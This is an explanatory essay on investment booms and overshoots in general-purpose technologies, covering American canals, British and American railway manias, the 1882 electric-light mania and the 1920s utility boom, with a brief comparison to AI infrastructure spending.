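# Investment booms and overshoots in general-purpose technologies, from railways and electricity to AI

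## What a general-purpose technology is and what it means to overinvest in one

A general-purpose technology is one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in the industries that adopt it. Steam power, electricity and the computer are the standard examples, and many economists expect artificial intelligence to join them. These technologies often need a lot of equipment before they are much use, so investors have to pay for power stations, cables or machines years before they know how many customers will come. Sometimes they pay for far more than customers turn out to need.

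Economists disagree about how large these episodes were, how much harm they did, and whether the AI spending of the 2020s is another one. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but a surprising amount arises because people use "overinvestment", "overshoot" and "bubble" to mean several different things.

### The three criteria, and the trouble with railways

A general-purpose technology adds to growth for longer than other technologies because it keeps improving and its users keep inventing things with it. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, explains the idea by contrasting steam power with a better bread oven, which helps bakers and hardly anyone else. The light bulb is a less clear case because nearly everyone bought one. But Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, point out that its effect on growth faded once the market was full. Output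 per hour stayed higher, but the light bulb no longer raised it further.

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg brought the term "general-purpose technology" into economics in the 1990s with three criteria, which *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2003) restates. The technology should spread to most sectors, improve over time and so keep lowering its users' costs, and make it easier to invent and produce new products or processes. Most technologies do each of these things a little, so the term is used for those that do them to an unusual degree.

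Electricity best meets the criterion of spread. Jovanovic and Rousseau found that American manufacturing industries adopted electric power in a strikingly uniform way. Computers spread less evenly, with some industries buying heavily by 1975 and others waiting until after 1985. Electricity also easily meets the criterion of invention, because once each machine had its own motor, factory owners could arrange machines in the order of the work instead of around a central drive shaft. But information technology improved much faster than electricity. Jovanovic and Rousseau estimate that its price fell at least 100 times faster than the price of electricity had.

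The computer also shows how late a technology can qualify as general-purpose. According to Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, the computer clearly was not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one in 1990, but there is no obvious date when it became one, so an investor in 1950 could not have relied on the label.

The internet meets all three criteria, but it isn't obviously a separate technology. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) lists it alongside semiconductors and digital technology, while Jovanovic and Rousseau treat information technology as a single technology. The distinction matters when estimating what the internet cost, because it affects which computers to include.

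Sources disagree on whether the railway, which only moves people and goods, is a general-purpose technology. Bekar and colleagues offer a narrow definition that excludes it, because a technology must have *many uses* across the economy. They prefer a broader definition that includes it, because a technology need only be *widely used*. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, treats steam as the general-purpose technology and the railway as one manifestation of it. The National Science Board's examples include steam engines but not railways. Li (2026), in *Do Major Technology Advancements Lead to Overinvestment?*, and the Institute of Economic Affairs (2016), a free-market think tank in London, simply count the railway as a general-purpose technology.

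For a study of investment, the broad definition seems the better choice because it includes railways. Cave, Waterson and Battisti (2023) observe in *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure* that railways and electricity networks require large sunk spending before they yield any value, whereas firms can buy computers a few at a time and see how well they work. In this respect, railways and electricity networks look much more like each other than like computers, so excluding railways would lose one of the most useful comparisons.

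Some economists also require a general-purpose technology to have had a large, lasting effect on the whole economy. Bekar and colleagues object, citing the laser, which hospitals, shops and observatories all use but which fitted into the existing economy without upheaval. The requirement would also bias a study of investment booms. If only technologies that transformed the economy count, the sample contains only successes, and booms will seem to turn out better than they usually do.

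### Counting the investment

Capital spending is what firms spend on long-lived assets. *Private Fixed Investment* (2019), a chapter of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis's handbook on its national accounts, defines these as assets used repeatedly in production for more than one year. Capital spending therefore includes structures, equipment, software and research, but not routine repairs.

*Gross investment* includes all the assets firms buy in a year, whether they add to existing assets or replace worn-out ones. *Net investment* is gross investment minus *depreciation*, the value that existing assets lose through wear, age and obsolescence. The *capital stock* is accumulated past investment minus the assets firms have scrapped. The net capital stock, which is the version that matters here, also subtracts depreciation. The *investment share of GDP* is a year's gross investment divided by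 that year's gross domestic product, both in current prices.

Suppose a country has a GDP of $1,000 billion, and its firms start the year with $100 billion worth of a new kind of machine, which loses a tenth of its value annually. They spend $30 billion on more machines, so gross investment is $30 billion and the investment share is 3 per cent. Of that spending, $10 billion offsets the year's depreciation, so net investment is $20 billion and the stock ends the year at $120 billion. If the firms then decide that $120 billion is the right amount, they need to spend only $12 billion the next year to maintain it. If GDP has not changed, the investment share drops to 1.2 per cent.

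Spending fell by 60 per cent and the makers of the machines had a very bad year, but every machine stayed in use. A *correction* is a fall in investment or share prices (or both) after a peak. Because any build-out that finishes will produce one, a correction is weak evidence that anyone built too much.

The investment share measures how much is spent on a technology, not how much that spending adds to output. BEA counts equipment as American investment even if it was made abroad, and subtracts imports elsewhere in the GDP calculation. Writers also often divide something other than a single year's investment by GDP. The Institute of Economic Affairs puts British railway investment between 1830 and 1850 at 36 per cent of GDP, but that figure divides two decades of spending by one year's output. Spread evenly, the spending comes to a little under 2 per cent of GDP a year.

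### Four meanings of "overshoot", on one toll road

People who say that investors overshot may mean that share prices were too high, that capacity exceeded demand, that investors lost money, or that society wasted its resources. A hypothetical toll road helps distinguish these meanings.

A company spends $100 million on a road between two towns. Its investors could earn 5 per cent elsewhere, so the road must bring in $5 million a year after $1 million in upkeep. At a toll of $2, that takes 3 million trips a year, the most the road can carry. Each trip saves the driver time and fuel worth $4.

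If the 3 million trips materialise, investors earn their 5 per cent, which is the *private return*. The economy as a whole saves $12 million a year in time and fuel, or $11 million after upkeep. That is 11 per cent of the cost, and it is the *social return*. The difference between the two returns is the savings that go to drivers rather than the company.

If traffic is just as forecast but speculators, each hoping to sell to the next, bid up the shares until the company is valued at $300 million, the result is a *bubble*: asset prices above what a reasonable forecast of future profits would justify. A high price alone does not prove a bubble, because the same road would reasonably be worth $125 million if investors came to accept a 4 per cent return. When the price falls back, those who bought at the top lose $200 million to those who sold to them, but the road still earns 5 per cent on what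 it cost to build.

Overcapacity can occur without a bubble. Suppose the company finds it can charge $2.50 without losing any drivers, and spends another $20 million on a second carriageway that traffic never needs. The extra lanes earn nothing, but the company still makes $6.5 million a year on $120 million, which is more than 5 per cent, so its shareholders have no complaint. The lanes may also be useful to society if they are the only dry way out of the valley when the river floods, although the company's tolls don't capture that benefit.

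If the government caps the toll on the original road at $1, revenue after upkeep falls to $2 million a year, and the road would sell for $40 million. If the owners borrowed most of their $100 million, they are bankrupt. But the road is as full as before, and drivers keep $9 million a year in savings, up from $6 million. The social return is still 11 per cent, so the region benefits even though the owners lose money.

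An investment can also earn a return for its investors while the economy as a whole loses. If the toll stays at $2 and the road stays full, but its noise and fumes cost the lakeside hotels $12 million a year in lost trade, the company still earns its 5 per cent and its shares trade at a sensible price. The economy, however, loses $1 million a year on the road, on top of the $100 million spent building it.

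In the case closest to what people usually mean by overinvestment, only half the expected drivers turn up, and they pay the full $2. The owners take in $2 million after upkeep and lose the same amount as they did under the toll cap. But the social return is now 5 per cent instead of 11, so the region roughly breaks even. The size of investors' losses is therefore almost no guide to whether society came out ahead. That depends on how many people used what was built and what it was worth to them.

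These problems tend to occur together, though their proportions can vary. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) notes that financial bubbles and overbuilding typically go together. Arguments about whether bubbles do any good are mostly about the last of the four meanings, social waste. In the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Productive Bubbles*, the economist William Janeway uses the title phrase for manias that wipe out investors but leave useful assets behind. The financial historian William Quinn is less positive, and told Harford (2025), in *Are bubbles good, actually?*, that bubble finance left Britain with a very inefficiently designed rail network.

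These two positions are more compatible than they look, because Janeway compares the railways Britain got with no railways, while Quinn compares them with the ones a planner might have laid out. A road with an 11 per cent social return is worth having, but it is still partly a waste if a better route would have carried the same traffic for $70 million.

The Institute of Economic Affairs would reply that nobody knows the better route beforehand, and that the money failed firms spend is no more wasted than a scientist's effort in disproving a theory. That is a fair defence of the first few failures, but it gets weaker with each company that repeats an experiment whose result is already known.

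### Why the verdict comes late

Of the four meanings, the one about capacity is the strict sense of *overshoot*: more capital than can earn its cost at the demand that actually arrives. When a road opens, that demand has not yet arrived. A critic can call the forecast foolish but cannot yet call the road an overshoot, since a foolish forecast may still prove right by luck and a careful one may fail. Li defines overinvestment as capital whose marginal product (what the last unit of it adds to output) has fallen below the market interest rate. Li shows that rational decisions can lead to it, because investors who do not know how much capital a technology can absorb may find out only by passing the limit.

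A bubble is different in principle because it depends on what a reasonable person could have forecast at the time, but according to EconoFact, reasonable expectations are very hard to tell from hype in practice.

Whether an investment counts as an overbuild also depends on when it is judged. EconoFact describes an overbuild as infrastructure beyond what the economy needs "at least for the immediate future". Suppose traffic on the half-empty toll road grows by 5 per cent a year. The road is still plainly an overshoot after five years, but after fifteen it is full, and an observer might then credit its founders with foresight.

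Money is worth less the later it arrives. Discounted at 5 per cent a year, the road's whole future income was worth about $81 million on opening day. The road cost $100 million, so its founders lost nearly a fifth of their investment even though the road eventually filled up. The same calculation for society, which includes drivers' savings, gives about $181 million. A road can therefore be fully used in the end and still have been overbuilt by its investors, and both sides in an argument about a past boom can have their numbers right.

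Waiting for demand to grow works only if the asset lasts until then. A road will last if it is maintained, but equipment that loses a fifth of its value every year has about 4 per cent of it left after fourteen years, so very little will be left to use if demand arrives then. Demand may also shift to a newer technology in the meantime.

A *capital overhang* is surplus capacity that holds down new investment until demand grows or the equipment wears out. One advantage of short-lived equipment is that the surplus disappears sooner. Suppose firms own $120 billion of equipment, but demand supports only $100 billion and isn't growing. If the equipment loses a fifth of its value a year and firms buy no more, the surplus is gone in less than a year. If it loses 2 per cent a year, as a long-lived structure might, suppliers face about nine years without an order.

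## Canals and railways: the nineteenth-century booms that set the pattern

American states borrowed heavily for canals in the 1830s and began to default in 1841. British investors paid for a burst of railway building in the 1840s, and American railroads doubled their mileage between 1865 and 1872, before the crash of 1873. These booms relied on different kinds of finance, which strongly affected how quickly building stopped once investors lost confidence.

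### Canals and state bonds

The canal boom began with the success of the Erie Canal, which New York state started digging in 1817 to connect the Hudson River with the Great Lakes. According to the Bush Center's *How 19th century canals and railroads transformed America*, the canal cut the cost of shipping a ton of freight by about 90 per cent and the travel time between Albany and Buffalo by two-thirds. Other states hoped to repeat this. *Canal Investment, 1815-1860* (Cranmer, 1960) estimates that Americans built more than 4,000 miles of canals in those years, for nearly $200 million.

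State governments sponsored most of the work and sold long-term bonds to pay for it. By 1841 they owed $198 million (Wallis, Sylla and Grinath 2004, *Sovereign Debt and Repudiation*), although about a third of that had gone into banks. Foreign investors supplied much of the money. The debt was roughly 15 per cent of GDP, but it had built up over many years, so it cannot be compared with annual investment as a share of GDP.

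States had different plans for paying the interest on their debts. New York set aside taxes on auctions and salt before it knew whether the canal would make money, and by 1824 these taxes alone nearly covered the interest. Pennsylvania raised no new taxes. It borrowed to pay the interest on its earlier loans and counted on tolls to cover the interest once its system was finished. The newer states around the Great Lakes expected rising land values to bring in more property tax.

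States kept borrowing after the financial panic of 1837, and more than half the state debt outstanding in 1841 dated from that year or later. According to *What Caused the Crisis of 1839?*, projects collapsed across the west and south in the summer of 1839. In an account quoted by Binder (2013), the Morris Canal and Banking Company of New Jersey defaulted in July on its obligations to Indiana, which soon had to cut back construction, and by the autumn other investment banks had failed to pay Illinois and Michigan, where work also slowed or stopped.

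Because so much of the money was in state bonds, defaults are a better guide to this bust than share prices. Eight states and the territory of Florida stopped paying their debts in 1841 and 1842. Pennsylvania and Maryland resumed payment after introducing property taxes, but five of the nine defaulters repudiated some or all of their debt. All five had borrowed to invest in banks, so some of the losses blamed on canals were due to banking.

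Wallis and colleagues argue that most states had not expected much canal revenue by 1841, and so reject the explanation that the states built too many canals and were disappointed by the tolls. These states ran out of money before there was enough traffic to judge whether the canals were worth building. Running out of money this early is good evidence that they borrowed too much, but much weaker evidence of an overshoot in the strict sense of more capacity than demand could support.

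### Part-paid shares and the British railway mania

British railway companies raised almost all their money from private individuals. The railways' promise was easy to believe because existing transport was so bad. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, notes that even with good roads, the price of coal doubled within about a dozen miles of the mine. Some early railways were also very profitable. The novelist Charlotte Brontë owned shares in a line that had paid a 10 per cent dividend for several years.

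Investors could pay for a new share in instalments. A subscriber paid a 10 per cent deposit and received a tradable certificate called scrip (Campbell and Turner, 2012, *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*). If Parliament authorised the line, the company then asked for the rest in instalments known as *calls*.

A subscriber to a £50 railway share might put down £5 and owe the other £45. If the market value of a fully paid share then rose 10 per cent to £55, the subscriber's £5 stake would double to £10. A fall of the same size would wipe out the stake, and the company could still demand the £45.

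This system also meant that spending came long after the decision to invest. Campbell and Turner's share index peaked on 8 August 1845. Promoters then submitted many new schemes by the deadline that November, and Parliament authorised a record 4,538 miles of railway in 1846, up from 805 miles in 1844. Construction usually began about a year after approval and took several years. Investment therefore peaked in 1847, about two years after share prices, according to Odlyzko's figures.

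| Year | Railway investment (£ million) | Share of GDP | Miles open | Revenue per mile (£) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 4.8 | 1.0% | 2,044 | 2,202 |
| 1844 | 5.0 | 1.0% | 2,148 | 2,328 |
| 1845 | 13.1 | 2.4% | 2,441 | 2,499 |
| 1846 | 30.0 | 5.2% | 3,036 | 2,470 |
| 1847 | 43.9 | 7.3% | 3,945 | 2,129 |
| 1848 | 33.1 | 5.7% | 5,345 | 1,833 |
| 1849 | 24.8 | 4.2% | 6,032 | 1,890 |
| 1850 | 13.1 | 2.5% | 6,621 | 1,918 |

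Share prices hit bottom in 1850 on Campbell and Turner's index, yet companies still spent as much that year as they had in 1845. Odlyzko argues that they had already spent so much on their lines that finishing them for a small return was better than abandoning them. This can be sensible. Suppose a company has spent £60 on a line that will be worth only £50 once finished, and finishing it takes another £40. The company should finish the line, because it would then lose £50 overall instead of the £60 it would lose by stopping. Record capital spending is therefore poor evidence that investors still believe in a boom.

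Campbell and Turner's index fell by 66 per cent from its peak to its low in April 1850. Investors who had bought before the boom lost less. An index of established railways in Campbell's *Cross-Section of a 'Bubble'* (2010) starts at 1,000 in January 1843, peaks at 1,718 and ends 1850 at 727, so an investor who held throughout lost 27 per cent but collected dividends. Holders of bonds and preference shares (which receive their dividends first) almost always did very well.

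Odlyzko also explains why ordinary shareholders did badly. Construction cost about 50 per cent more than planned, revenue was 30 to 40 per cent below forecast, and operating expenses took half of revenue instead of the expected 40 per cent. The official forecasts were for returns of only about 7 per cent a year. A line with a 7 per cent forecast that missed its projections by these average amounts would have earned about 2.5 per cent, less than the 3 per cent that government bonds had paid in 1844. Campbell's figures for actual dividends are close to this estimate. He finds that dividends on established railways had fallen to 2.9 per cent of shareholders' paid-in capital by the end of 1850.

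By the same arithmetic, the revenue shortfall alone would have cut the 7 per cent return to about 4.6 per cent, and the cost overrun alone to about 4.7 per cent. Low traffic therefore reduced returns about as much as high construction costs did. There was still an overshoot, because there was too little traffic for the lines to earn their cost. Revenue per mile fell by 27 per cent between 1845 and 1848 and did not pass its 1845 level until 1856.

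### Whether the investors were irrational

Odlyzko thinks ordinary arithmetic could have exposed the market's mistake. British railways took in about £6 million in 1845. For investors to earn the profits they hoped for on the planned network, revenue had to reach about £60 million by 1850 or 1852, over 10 per cent of GDP. Actual revenue in 1852 was £15 million. Hardly anyone at the time added up the forecasts this way, although in the 1830s *traffic takers*, who counted the people and goods already moving by road and canal, had predicted demand for individual lines well.

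Investors had a reason to ignore the pessimists, because critics had also called an earlier railway mania a folly and it had made money. Odlyzko's *This time is different* (2010) describes that mania, in the 1830s, as wildly speculative but profitable for investors. The optimists were also right about how large the industry would become. British railways took in £109.4 million in 1905, but that was half a century too late for the people who had paid for them.

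Campbell and Turner examined the lists of subscribers that Parliament printed in 1845 and 1846 and found that merchants provided 30.7 per cent of the capital, while women and clergymen provided 1.2 per cent. The top 4 per cent of investors put in half the money. These figures count against the popular explanation that clergymen, widows and other amateurs got carried away. Railway insiders also invested heavily, and their choices did no better than those of other experienced investors, so it is hard to describe the mania as a swindle by people who knew it would fail.

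Experienced people can make bad forecasts, so Campbell (2010) tested the prices themselves, comparing established railways with twenty large companies in other industries for each of 417 weeks. When Campbell allowed only for current dividends and risk, the railways were significantly more expensive in between 31 and 110 weeks, depending on the method. When Campbell also allowed for later dividend growth, the difference was not significant in any week. Campbell concludes that there was no bubble in the economic sense.

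I would not take this as a refutation of Odlyzko.

Campbell's sample contains only railways that were already running in 1843, while Odlyzko's argument is mostly about the new lines. The test also uses dividends that nobody in 1845 had seen, so it shows that prices fitted a good short-term forecast. Campbell's later paper, *Myopic Rationality in a Mania* (2012), similarly describes investors as predicting the next few dividends well and the more distant ones badly.

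That leaves a disagreement about whether neglecting the long run is irrational. Odlyzko's case is strongest for mid-1846, when Parliament had approved thousands of miles of track and investors could have worked out that the network would be unprofitable. Odlyzko concedes that the case is less conclusive for mid-1845, when shares peaked. So there is better evidence that investors should have stopped building than that they should have recognised the top of the market. Another explanation for the share prices is the changing risk of adopting a new technology, which Pástor and Veronesi proposed for American railroads. *'The Greatest Bubble in History'* (Campbell and Turner, 2010) finds little support for this explanation in Britain.

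The losses did not put the British off for long. Another mania in the 1860s added about as much track as the one in the 1840s, according to Odlyzko's *The railway mania of the 1860s* (2022).

### Fishlow's test of building ahead of demand

American railroads had a reputation for being built through empty country before settlers arrived. If they were, they were overbuilt when they opened, and their owners were betting that the lines would attract customers. The economic historian Albert Fishlow tested whether this was true of the Midwest before the Civil War in a 1965 book. *Did Railroads Induce or Follow Economic Growth?*, by Atack, Bateman and colleagues, summarises his method.

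Fishlow first looked at the interest on construction bonds, since lenders should have demanded a higher rate for the risk of financing a railroad with no customers. Fishlow then examined profits. A line built too early should lose money at first and do better as settlers arrive. Finally, Fishlow compared the order of construction with how many people already lived in each place, because railroads that led settlement would have gone into thinly populated areas early.

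All three pieces of evidence suggest that Midwestern railroads were not built ahead of demand. The railroads went mostly where people and farms already were, and they were largely profitable from the beginning.

Atack and colleagues measured how much railroads changed the places they reached, which Fishlow had not done. They took 278 counties that had no railroad in 1850 and compared those that gained one by 1860 with those that did not, using 1840 data to allow for differences in earlier growth. Railroads had only a small effect on population density, as Fishlow believed, but they accounted for somewhat more than half of the growth of Midwestern towns and cities in the 1850s. A railroad built where farmers have already settled can therefore still create much of its later traffic by helping towns grow.

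The comparison needed counties with records going back to 1840, which excluded many in northern Michigan, northern Wisconsin and inland Iowa. Those are some of the places where one would most expect railroads to have been built before settlers arrived. Fishlow's result also doesn't cover lines built after the Civil War.

### Railroad bonds and the crash of 1873

The American railroad network doubled from 35,000 miles in 1865 to 70,000 in 1872, according to the financial historian Liaquat Ahamed in *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression* (2026). Spending peaked in the early 1870s at $400 million a year, which Ahamed puts at nearly 5 per cent of GDP, though estimates of the railroads' share differ. Stock markets were small, so companies raised more than three-quarters of the money by selling bonds, many of them in Europe. Congress had also given some western railroads land along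 their routes, which they could sell to settlers.

The largest project of the early 1870s was the Northern Pacific, a line from Lake Superior to Puget Sound. Jay Cooke, the most prominent banker in the country, promised to raise $100 million for it. But the Franco-Prussian War of 1870 unsettled European markets for two years, and American railroads had duplicated one another's lines. By the autumn of 1872, barely 100 of about 350 railroad companies were paying dividends. By the start of 1873, Cooke had raised only $14 million, and he began lending the railroad his depositors' money.

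New York's largest banks stopped lending to Cooke's firm on 18 September 1873, and it closed. The stock exchange suspended trading for ten days. Within two years, a third of all American railroad bonds had stopped paying interest, and construction of new lines had halted. Ahamed estimates that the crash set the network back by about five years. Two smaller booms followed, in 1881 and 1893, and both ended in busts.

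Ahamed blames part of the trouble on building in thinly populated states, and names Michigan, Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. Fishlow had found that railroads in the same region made money in the 1850s. Both can be right, because the first companies could choose the best routes, and those that came twenty years later had to build alongside them or where there was less traffic.

### How far the parallel with AI goes

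In June 2026 Ahamed argued that the AI boom could end in a similar way. Technology companies were on course to spend $800 billion to $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure, or 2 to 3 per cent of GDP. Each feared losing to the others, so they had started to borrow as well as spend their profits. Ahamed also compared the war in the Middle East with the Franco-Prussian War, because it threatened a source of capital that the companies relied on.

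A boom that depends on finding new lenders can end abruptly, whatever the demand for what it is building. In 1839 and 1873, construction stopped soon after lenders stopped lending. British railway companies, by contrast, kept building through a severe financial panic in 1847 because their shareholders had already promised them the money. The drawback of this secure funding was that it allowed the companies to keep adding track for years after the market had turned.

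The parallel is weaker for the borrowers. Unlike the Northern Pacific, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta have large profits from other businesses, and Ahamed accepts that these profits have paid for much of the AI spending. The companies most like the Northern Pacific are those that need outside money to meet their commitments. Ahamed mentions the AI start-ups and, among the larger firms, Oracle.

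Ahamed also shows that many railroads had too little traffic, but offers no such evidence about AI and stresses how quickly people have adopted it. The history of 1873 is a good reason to look at who is lending to AI companies and on what terms, but we can't infer from it whether the data centres will have enough customers.

Ahamed takes some comfort from the fact that the railroads survived and supported American growth for half a century. They could do so partly because they were durable. According to a commentary in the Cyprus Mail, railway track remained useful for decades, while AI models and the servers that run them have much shorter lives. Whoever took over a bankrupt data centre would keep the building and power connection, but might have to replace the chips before demand caught up.

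### What the railroads were worth to the economy

Bondholders' losses alone do not show whether the railroads were worth building, because the railroads also benefited farmers and manufacturers. In *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth* (1962), the economist Robert Fogel proposed measuring this benefit by the *social saving*, which is what it would have cost to send a year's rail freight by river, canal and wagon, minus what it actually cost to send it by rail. If a railroad carried a ton of wheat for $5 and the best alternative would have cost $7, the social saving is $2 a ton.

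In his 1964 book, Fogel put the social saving from shipping farm goods by rail at no more than about 2.7 per cent of national output in 1890. This was surprisingly small, since many historians had thought that American growth was impossible without railroads. Waterways already reached much of the country's farmland, and Fogel argued that without railroads Americans would have dug more canals.

Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, approach the question through the value of farmland. They first calculate the cheapest freight route between every pair of counties, by rail, water or wagon. They then give each county a score for *market access*, which is roughly

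market access of county *o* = sum over all other counties *d* of (population of *d* ÷ *τ*<sup>*θ*</sup>)

Here *τ* is the cost of trading between the two counties, where 1.1 means that transport adds 10 per cent to the price of the goods. *θ* measures how strongly trade responds to that cost. A county scores highly if it can reach many people cheaply. If *θ* is 8, raising transport costs from 10 to 20 per cent of the price halves what a distant city adds to the score.

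Next, they estimate how much farmland rose in value when a county's market access improved. Finally, they remove every railroad from the 1890 map, recalculate the scores and estimate what the land would have been worth. Its total value falls by about 60 per cent. That is equivalent to an annual loss of a little over 3 per cent of national output, which is larger than Fogel's figure but not enormously so. They also find that extra canals would have made up for little of the loss.

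Their estimate is larger partly because it counts indirect effects. Fogel's method shows little loss for a farm beside a river, which could still ship its grain cheaply without railroads. But many of the farm's customers lived in places that only railroads could reach cheaply, and the market access measure includes the loss of those customers.

Both estimates are about farming. Hornbeck and Rotemberg, in *Railroads, Reallocation, and the Rise of American Manufacturing*, look at factories and find much larger gains for the economy as a whole. They argue that many manufacturers were too small, meaning that an extra dollar spent on labour and materials would have produced more than a dollar's worth of goods. Railroads helped these firms expand. Fogel's method misses this gain because it assumes that labour and capital were already in their best uses.

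These estimates all compare the value of the whole network with having no railroads. They do not show that the last lines built before a crash were worth their cost, and a second line between the same two towns adds much less than the first. It is also unclear who would have chosen better routes. Odlyzko (2016) shares William Quinn's view that the British network was inefficient, but thinks that central planners in the 1840s would probably have built a worse one, because they shared the period's mistaken ideas about how economies grow.

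## Electricity, 1880 to 1935: slow adoption, then a boom in utilities

British investors put £2.2 million into electric-light companies in 1882 and lost much of it. American factories did not get their largest gains from electricity until the 1920s, when investment in the utilities that supplied them was booming. Several of the companies that controlled those utilities failed in the early 1930s, but Americans bought more electricity in 1935 than in 1929.

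### The electric-light mania of 1882

Two kinds of electric light were available by 1880. Arc lamps, in which current jumps a gap between two carbon rods, suited streets and foundries but were too harsh and noisy for a living room. Incandescent bulbs, which Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan had recently demonstrated, could compete with gas indoors. Nobody yet knew which systems would work reliably or whose patents would hold up.

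According to Kennedy and Delargy's *The False Start* (2025), 39 ventures raised the £2.2 million, and about half of it went to the Anglo-American Brush company and its licensees. Brush owned the rights outside North America to a well-regarded arc-lighting system, and sold regional licences to new companies, which raised the money from the public. As in the railway mania, investors paid only part of a share's price at first and owed the rest. In the New Zealand Herald's *Electric Lighting*, a London correspondent described £4 Brush shares selling for £39, and investors rushing into any scheme with "a spark of electricity in it".

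In August 1882 Brush's directors paid the licence money out to shareholders as a special dividend and gave themselves a bonus. In December they demanded more money from shareholders to repay undisclosed bank loans. The directors and their allies held fully paid shares, so they owed nothing. The licensees now had unreliable equipment and a supplier that could not afford to support it. Brush had also sold them rights to an incandescent lamp whose inventor had already sold the same rights to someone else. Shares in the most important licensee fell from £12 in June to £3 at the end of the year. By the end of 1885 all but one of the licensees had gone into liquidation, and their shareholders had recovered less than a tenth of their cash.

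Share prices collapsed, but there was very little overcapacity. The £2.2 million was about a twentieth of what British railway companies had spent in 1847 alone, and much of it went on patents and dividends instead of generators. At the end of 1882 The Economist expected electricity to become profitable eventually, but not for that year's over-eager investors (Kennedy and Delargy, *Shorting the Future?*, 2020).

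The more lasting harm was that Britain then built too little. When Brush offered 5,000 new shares in 1887, investors took 1,354. Shiman's *Explaining the Collapse of the British Electrical Supply Industry in the 1880s* (1993) reports that the United States had almost 2,000 central power stations in 1891, while Britain had only 25 in 1889 by one count.

Many historians have blamed this gap on the Electric Lighting Act of August 1882, which let a local authority buy out a private electricity supplier after 21 years for only the second-hand value of its equipment. But *Shorting the Future?* finds that the Act had no perceptible effect on the industry's stock market launch. Councils bought fourteen suppliers from their shareholders before 1914, and those shareholders had earned an average of almost 13 per cent a year. Councils acquired another three from liquidators, and the shareholders of those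 three got nothing. Kennedy and Delargy think the Act mattered more after the crash, because a wave of new suppliers sold shares once Parliament was expected to extend the 21 years to 42. So the law probably did not burst the bubble, but it did discourage some of the building that might have followed.

Cheap gas is another common explanation. In the early 1880s gas cost $2.25 per thousand cubic feet in New York and 79 cents in London. Shiman attributes only 21 cents of that difference to more expensive coal and labour, and most of the rest to monopoly profits, inefficiency and bribes. American gas companies therefore had plenty of room to cut prices to compete with electric light, but were slow to do so. Electric light also sold on quality. Most American cities were willing to pay 5 to 40 per cent more than the price of gas for arc street lamps.

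### From evening lighting to daytime power

Edison opened a showcase power station at Holborn Viaduct in London in March 1882 and the Pearl Street station in New York that September. Early stations mostly sold lighting, so their generators ran in the evening and sat idle for the rest of the day, which made each hour of operation expensive. A generator that costs $1,000 a year to own has to bring in about 68 cents an hour to cover that cost if it runs four hours a day, but only about 23 cents if it runs twelve.

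Utilities therefore offered low rates to tram companies and factories, which needed power during the day. According to Gould's *Electric Light and Power* (1946), lighting's share of American utilities' electricity revenue fell from 85 per cent in 1902 to 61 per cent in 1917, while the share from industrial motors rose from 12 to about 35 per cent. Over those fifteen years, output grew tenfold and average revenue per kilowatt-hour fell from 3.4 cents to 2 cents.

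Power stations also improved. Steam turbines replaced piston engines and became more efficient as they grew larger. Gould estimated that generating a kilowatt-hour took 7.3 pounds of coal in 1902, 3.4 pounds in 1917 and 1.8 pounds in 1927.

### Why factories waited until the 1920s

Electric motors made up 5 per cent of the power equipment in American factories in 1899, 55 per cent in 1919 and 82 per cent in 1929, according to Gould's figures. But a factory could install motors without changing much about how it worked.

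In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. The machines had to stand where the belts could reach them, and the building had to be strong enough to hold up the shafts. The shafts kept turning even when only a few machines were in use, and a repair could stop the whole factory.

Early electric factories kept much of this arrangement. Under *group drive*, each of several motors turned a shorter shaft that powered a group of machines. Owners often just added these motors to their existing equipment.

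*Unit drive* gave each machine its own motor, which made the shafts and belts unnecessary. Owners could now build lighter, single-storey factories and arrange machines in the order the work required. Materials moved through the factory faster and with less backtracking, and workers could alter one department without shutting down the others. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, emphasise that these gains went well beyond energy savings.

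David and Wright argue that factory owners delayed electrification largely because their old buildings and machines still worked. Suppose an old factory makes a chair for $10 in wages, materials and power. A new electric factory could make it for $8, but would also have to earn $3 a chair to pay for itself, bringing the total to $11. The owner therefore keeps the old factory until it wears out. If rebuilding the old design would then also cost $3 a chair, each chair would cost $13, so the owner builds the electric factory instead.

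The price of electricity also affected adoption. David and Wright find that factory electrification gathered momentum only after 1914 to 1917, when regional utilities' rates fell substantially in real terms. Investment conditions were good in the 1920s, so many firms built new factories, which they could design around unit drive.

The effect on productivity was large. In American manufacturing, *total factor productivity*, the amount of output produced from a given amount of labour and capital, had risen by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades. Between 1919 and 1929 it rose by more than 5 per cent a year. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries, as David first reported in *Computer and Dynamo* (1991). Such a widespread gain suggests a common cause rather than a few lucky inventions.

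Factories also began to need less capital for each unit of output. Between 1899 and 1909, the ratio of capital to output had risen in all 17 industry groups that David and Wright examined, but during the 1920s it fell in 15 of them. The improvement tended to be greater in industries that had electrified more.

The labour market changed too. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers therefore had good reason to use labour more carefully and to keep experienced workers. David and Wright think that the new factories and the new labour market reinforced each other, so electricity should not be credited with all of the 5 per cent.

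### The utility boom and its holding companies

Utilities had to build power stations and transmission lines to meet this demand. *Capital in Transportation, Communications, and Public Utilities* (Ulmer, 1960) estimates that privately owned electric utilities in the United States spent $271 million on plant and equipment in 1921 and $792 million in 1924. They spent between $650 million and $770 million every year after that until 1930. Their capital stock, adjusted for depreciation and changes in prices, doubled between the start of 1923 and the start of 1931.

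Utilities spent $699 million in 1929, about 0.7 per cent of American GDP and a tenth of the share that British railways had reached in 1847. This figure excludes the motors and wiring that factories bought, which are harder to count.

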